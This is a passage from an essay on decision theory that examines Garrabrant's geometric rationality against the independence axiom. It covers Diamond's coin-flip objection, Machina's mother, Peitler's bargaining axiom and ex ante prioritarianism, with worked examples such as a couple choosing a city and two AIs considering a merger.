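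Garrabrant's couple fits neither description. When the offer has failed, the couple still scores the two policies over all the worlds it started with, including the 80 percent with California. The Atlanta policy still comes out ahead, so the couple prefers Atlanta when it packs, as it did when it planned a week earlier. Ihor gave a similar answer for a different kind of agent, one that aims at the long-run growth of its wealth. He said such an agent's preference was always about the whole course of events, so it never has to override or revise anything.

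This makes it harder to say what the couple means by preferring Boston to Atlanta. A reader of Garrabrant's post asked about this, since the couple supposedly has this preference even while refusing to switch. Garrabrant replied that California, unlike Atlanta, is good enough for Bob to make the arrangement fair. So "we prefer Boston" describes what the couple would choose if the two cities had been the only possibilities all along, not what they want after losing California. Bob alone would still rather live in Boston, but Garrabrant is defending the couple's preferences.

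Gustafsson has a reply that doesn't depend on the dilemma. He thinks it is irrational for agents to care about how they reached a choice as well as about what they can now get. He argues that your reasons for adopting a plan have no force once the branches that gave rise to them are closed, just as money you can't recover shouldn't affect what you do next. One of Ihor's critics similarly says that an agent who violates consequentialism about choice points passes up an option that would better satisfy its preferences in its actual circumstances.

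Bradley and Stefánsson offer an answer to this for agents who care about fairness. They argue that a chance of something can be good for a person in itself, even if she doesn't get it, and that abandoning the plan would destroy this benefit. On their view, if the couple would always switch to Boston, then Alice never had a one in five chance of Atlanta. The couple therefore has a reason to keep to the plan at the moment of choice, for Alice's sake rather than for the sake of the plan itself.

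## One prize and two claimants

The idea that fairness can require giving someone a chance is older than Garrabrant's post. Economists have argued about it since 1967, when Peter Diamond used it to attack a theorem by John Harsanyi. In Diamond's example, which is simpler than the couple's, two people have equal claims to one indivisible good.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

Harsanyi's theorem, from 1955, is about a group whose members are all VNM rational. It assumes that the group is VNM rational as well, and that the group respects unanimous preferences: if every member likes one lottery at least as much as another, so does the group. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities,

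W = w₁·U₁ + w₂·U₂ + … + wₙ·Uₙ.

In outline, the proof starts from the condition that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too. The group's ranking can therefore depend only on the members' expected utilities. These are linear in the probabilities, and the independence axiom makes the group's utility linear in them too, so the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, perhaps with a constant added. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) points out that the theorem doesn't specify the weights.

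Diamond's objection is that a weighted sum leaves no room for a fair lottery. Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections*, sets out the example with a utility of 1 for getting the good and 0 for missing it:

| | First person gets it | Second person gets it | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Second person | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A group that adds utilities has no reason to flip the coin, but many people think it should. Segal finds the same view in Euripides, where Clytemnestra tells Agamemnon that the Greeks should have drawn lots to decide whose daughter would die. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* develops the example into a set of impossibility theorems, which show that even very weak requirements for fair chances conflict with the independence axiom.

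Garrabrant's score matches Diamond's view, since it is 0.5 for the coin flip and 0 for either direct gift. But it is also 0 for throwing the good away. If no coin were available, a geometrically rational group would be indifferent between giving the good to one person and to nobody, which is hard to defend as fairness. Diamond's objection doesn't require this indifference. For example, the sum of the square roots of the two people's expected utilities also favors the flip, but ranks either gift above throwing the good away.

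People who defend adding utilities usually consider each way the coin could land. Whichever way it lands, one person gets the good, and that is exactly as good as the other person getting it, so the flip can't be better than a direct gift. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that this comparison covers only who ends up with the good and leaves out the chances each person had. They suggest that a 50% chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself, because chances have diminishing marginal value. On their account, the flip's extra value is a benefit to the two people, so a group could count it by adding utilities. In Garrabrant's score, by contrast, each person's utility stays linear in the chances, and the flip scores higher because of how the utilities are combined.

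### Why the mother does not flip again

Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) gave the best-known version of the case. A mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she strictly prefers flipping a coin to choosing one. If her son loses the flip, he can remind her that she prefers a coin flip to giving his sister the treat, and ask her to flip again. If she always acted on that preference, nobody would ever get the treat.

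Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, point out that the problem gets worse if the mother slightly favors one child. She may still like a coin flip best, but if she reconsiders after the flip, the less favored child will never get the treat.

Machina answers that the mother should keep counting the risk her children have already taken. He calls that risk "consumed" rather than "irrelevant", as quoted in Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. The son had a half chance of getting the treat, and the mother still takes that into account when she hands it over. Lotito regards this as essentially the same as resolute choice, and Alice and Bob reason the same way when they move to Atlanta.

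Flipping again whenever her daughter wins would be unfair by the mother's own standard. As Bradley and Stefánsson note, her son would then have a three-quarters chance of the treat and her daughter a quarter. Garrabrant's score for that plan is √(3/4 × 1/4), or about 0.43, against 0.5 for a single flip. If she flips again no matter who wins, the chances stay equal, but the loser of the second flip has the same complaint.

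But most people don't behave like Machina's mother. In *When Fair Isn’t Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) asked subjects to divide ten blue lottery tickets between two households, one of which already held all ten red tickets. One of the twenty tickets would win. The most common choice was to give all ten blue tickets to the household with none, so that each had an even chance. But when subjects who had done this learned that the winning ticket was blue, they typically changed the split to five each, which gives the household with the red tickets a 75 percent chance overall.

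Many subjects included the second division in a plan they made before the draw, and those who switched were especially likely to want to keep the option of switching, so this wasn't just a failure of foresight. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable preference for the simple rule of treating people equally at whatever point one is choosing. So the intuition behind Diamond's coin flip is widespread, but it often comes with a willingness to flip again, which Machina and Garrabrant both have to reject.

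### Whether the couple has preferences at all

One reader of Garrabrant's post objected, citing Harsanyi's theorem, that adding utilities is the only way for a group to choose that preserves its members' rationality. The reader accepted that a couple may have good practical reasons to use another rule, such as limited information or a need to keep people honest, but argued that we should then call it a decision procedure or an institution, not a preference. The reader also rejected the name "geometric rationality", since economists already have names for the rule, including Nash bargaining. He thought people who hear it described as a kind of rationality will wrongly take it as a reason to reject the VNM axioms.

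Garrabrant had asked this reader whether Bob can have preferences and, if so, why the couple can't. The reader answered that it depends on what "preferences" means, but that rules for group choice don't behave like preferences.

This answer assumes what is in dispute. Harsanyi's theorem shows that a group can't be VNM rational, respect unanimity and also favor the coin flip, but not that the group should give up the flip. The reader needs a separate reason to think that whatever breaks independence isn't a preference, and Garrabrant challenges the reader to find one that applies to couples but not to individuals. If Bob also has to balance competing desires, he may have the same problem as the couple. Still, one can accept that couples use the geometric rule without accepting that individuals do.

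Wei Dai, commenting on the same post, recalled an example he had sent to a mailing list about two AIs considering a merger. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each assigns a utility of 1 to any future in which at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its own item, and 0 to every other future. At most one can succeed, and both can fail by fighting a destructive war or dividing the universe equally.

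Suppose the two AIs hand everything to a new AI that maximizes the sum of their utilities. It will pursue whichever goal has the better odds, even if the difference is tiny. If the AIs know the odds in advance, the one with the worse odds will refuse to merge. Both would agree only if the new AI gave each goal close to a 50 percent chance, but no VNM-rational agent strictly prefers such a lottery to both of its outcomes. Dai concluded that two rational AIs may be able to merge only into an "irrational" one.

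Another reader replied that the AIs could flip a coin they both trust, then build an ordinary maximizer of the winner's utility function. This works for paperclips and staples, and the new AI never violates the axiom. It also suggests that the parties can agree to randomize without randomizing becoming part of anyone's preferences. But the two AIs chose the flip together, so anyone who counts the pair as an agent will say that the pair preferred it.

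Flipping a coin to decide who chooses would be a poor solution for Alice and Bob. With the illustrative utilities from earlier, Alice would choose Atlanta even if Bob got the California offer, while Bob would choose California with Boston as the fallback. Before the flip, her expected utility would be 0.5 and his 0.55, giving a product of 0.275, compared with 0.3696 for the Atlanta policy.

They could do better by building an ordinary maximizer that weights each spouse's utility by dividing it by what that spouse expects from the Atlanta policy, 0.44 for Alice and 0.84 for Bob, and then adds the results. Garrabrant's opening post chooses scales the same way to make adding utilities agree with the Nash solution. The Atlanta policy then scores 2 and the Boston policy about 1.98. If the offer fails, Atlanta still beats Boston, by about 1.60 to 1.50, so the maximizer moves there without considering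 what might have happened in California. The couple would get the policy they want from an agent that obeys independence. They would violate the axiom only in choosing the weights, which depend on how likely California was at the start.

### Bargaining with no benefit from randomization

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, starts from the other side of the dispute by assuming that an arbitrator should be VNM rational, and asks which bargaining solutions such an arbitrator could use. Under his central axiom, "no benefit of randomization", any option that is among the best when the parties can't use lotteries must remain among the best when they can. Lotteries may add options as good as the existing best, but not better ones.

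Nash bargaining fails this test. Peitler's proof uses options that give each of two parties a utility between 0 and 1, with at least one party getting no more than some number x. If x = 0.2, the highest product without lotteries is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, which the parties reach by giving one of them 1 and the other 0.2. With lotteries, they can flip a coin over who gets the 1, so each expects 0.6 and the product rises to 0.36. The two options that were best without lotteries are no longer best, so the axiom fails. The same happens for every x between 0 and 1, because the flip raises the product by ((1 − x)/2)². Nash avoided the problem by assuming that lotteries were available, so the conflict appears only when others extend his solution to cases without them.

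Peitler's alternative is relative utilitarianism. It sets each party's utility to 0 at what that party gets without an agreement and to 1 at that party's best available option, and the arbitrator picks the option with the highest sum. In the example, the coin flip and the two unequal options all have a sum of 1.2, so the arbitrator may flip the coin but doesn't have to. Peitler proves that this is the only solution that satisfies his axiom, several standard ones, and a requirement that any mixture of two best options is also best.

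Peitler's rule is closer to Garrabrant's than this suggests. Suppose Alice and Bob can choose only between the two policies, and each gets zero if they can't agree. Their rescaled utilities sum to about 1.93 for the Atlanta policy and 1.91 for the Boston policy. In the plain choice between the cities, Boston has the higher sum, about 1.67 to 1.40. So a relative utilitarian couple switches its fallback from Boston to Atlanta, just as Garrabrant's does. Peitler can call this rational because he requires VNM preferences within each bargaining problem but allows them to change a lot from one problem to the next. For example, if the couple could also choose to live in Atlanta whether or not the offer came, Alice's best option would improve and the two policies would tie exactly. Peitler's axiom therefore counts against preferring the coin flip, but it doesn't rule out Alice and Bob's switch.

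Peitler also tries to explain why the coin flip seems attractive. People may care about how a decision is made, so that losing a public coin flip hurts less than being passed over, and winning one feels better than being favored. A coin is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from helping a friend. None of these reasons requires giving up the VNM axioms. To set aside the first, he suggests imagining that the arbitrator flips the coin in secret, and asking whether that would still be better than just giving the good to someone.

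I think many people's enthusiasm fades at this point, but the test doesn't settle the matter.

Even a secret flip gives each person a real chance, which Bradley and Stefánsson hold is good for that person in itself. Peitler's explanations fit the couple's case less well than they fit the coin flip, because nobody chose the 80 percent chance of California as a fair procedure, Atlanta and Boston are not tied, and there is no biased arbitrator to restrain.

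### Ex ante prioritarianism

Moral philosophers know a close relative of Garrabrant's rule as ex ante prioritarianism. Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. They apply an increasing, strictly concave function f to each person's well-being before adding, so that a gain counts for less at a higher level. When outcomes are uncertain, they can do this in two ways:

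- Ex post: apply f to each person's well-being in each final outcome, add across people, and take the expected value.
- Ex ante: take each person's expected well-being, apply f to it, and add across people.

With one treat and two children, the ex post version ranks the coin flip equal to giving the treat to either child outright, because every outcome has one winner and one loser. The ex ante version ranks the flip higher, because it applies f to each child's expectation, and the flip makes those equal. The logarithm of Garrabrant's score is w₁·ln E₁ + w₂·ln E₂, a sum of concave functions of each party's expectation. With equal weights and no expectation of zero, this is ex ante prioritarianism with f as the logarithm. Unlike most prioritarian rankings, it doesn't require a common scale for different people's utilities.

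The ex ante version seems to have an advantage over the ex post one, which can choose an option that gives everyone a lower expectation than another available option. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, argues that the ex ante version has much the same problem once there is a sequence of choices. In his example, a fair coin decides which of two choices a group will face. The numbers here are illustrative and use Garrabrant's product:

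| | Equal option | Unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| After heads | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.85 and 0.25 |
| After tails | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.85 |

After either result, the equal option has the higher product, 0.25 to 0.2125, so a group that considers only its remaining options will choose it. Each person's expectation before the flip is therefore 0.5. It would have been 0.55 if the group were going to choose the unequal option whatever the result. Gustafsson shows that an example of this kind exists for every strictly concave f.

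Keeping to a policy avoids the problem. Before the flip, the plan of always choosing the unequal option scores 0.3025, compared with 0.25 for always choosing the equal one and about 0.253 for choosing the unequal option after only one of the two results. A plan that gives everyone a higher expectation has a higher geometric score, so if a group such as Garrabrant's couple picks the highest-scoring plan and follows it, no other available plan would have given everyone a higher expectation.

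Gustafsson considers this reply and raises two difficulties. First, the group has to pick a moment from which to calculate expectations, and any choice seems arbitrary. With the illustrative utilities, the choice of moment can change Alice and Bob's best plan. Suppose that a year before the move, they thought Bob had only a 10 percent chance of getting the California job. The best plan from that point is to live in Boston whenever California falls through, even if the chance rises to 80 percent in the meantime. If they calculate a week before the decision, when the chance is 80 percent, the best fallback is Atlanta. Garrabrant's post makes the question harder to avoid, because he says that a couple who never discussed the fallback might still follow the policy they would have chosen if they had thought about it in advance, but he doesn't say how far in advance.

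Gustafsson also considers starting from each agent's first choice, but then two people who each make one of the two choices can still lower everyone's expected well-being. Starting from the beginning of time avoids that, but people who might never have existed may have had no expected well-being at that point.

The other difficulty is that a group keeping to its plan sometimes knowingly favors the better off. After heads, it gives one person 0.85 and the other 0.25, although it could give both 0.5. This is awkward for prioritarians, whose view starts from concern for the worse off, but less so for Garrabrant, who wants fairness across all the worlds that were possible at the start. He still has to tell the person with 0.25 that this is fair because of a coin flip that is already over.

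### Looking for weaker axioms

Garrabrant has no counterpart to the VNM theorem for geometric rationality. In the LessWrong post "Concave Utility Question", he looked for axioms weaker than independence that would at least guarantee a concave utility function over lotteries. Such a function values a mixture of lotteries at no less than the weighted average of their values.

He kept completeness, transitivity and continuity as axioms A1 to A3, and replaced independence with two of its consequences:

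- A4: a mixture of two lotteries is never worse than the worse of the two.
- A5: if mixing some of A into B doesn't improve on B, then A is no better than B.

Garrabrant left out the consequence that a mixture is never better than both of its parts, which forbids preferring the coin flip. With finitely many utility functions, geometrically rational preferences satisfy all five axioms.

For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, A1 to A4 guarantee a quasi-concave utility function, meaning one that never values a mixture below its lowest-valued part. A proof in the replies considers mixtures of the worst and best lotteries. A4 implies that these mixtures never get worse as the share of the best lottery rises. Continuity implies that every other lottery is exactly as good as one of these mixtures, so the share of the best lottery in the mixture can serve as that lottery's utility.

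Concavity is a stronger condition, and the five axioms don't guarantee it. A counterexample uses two outcomes, with x as the probability of one of them, and ranks lotteries by

u(x) = 1/2 − (x − 1/3)³(x − 2/3).

This function rises until x = 7/12 and then falls, which is enough to satisfy the axioms. But it flattens out at x = 1/3 before rising again, which a concave function can't do. Relabeling the utilities while keeping their order can remove the flat spot by stretching the scale around the value 1/2. But u also equals 1/2 at x = 2/3, where it is falling, so the same stretch makes the function infinitely steep there and no longer concave. So no concave function represents these preferences.

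The discussion ended with doubt that any simple axioms would guarantee concavity, which seems to need more structure than a ranking of lotteries provides. A concave utility function need not be a geometric mean of expected utilities, so even a theorem of the kind Garrabrant wanted would not have derived his own definition from axioms.
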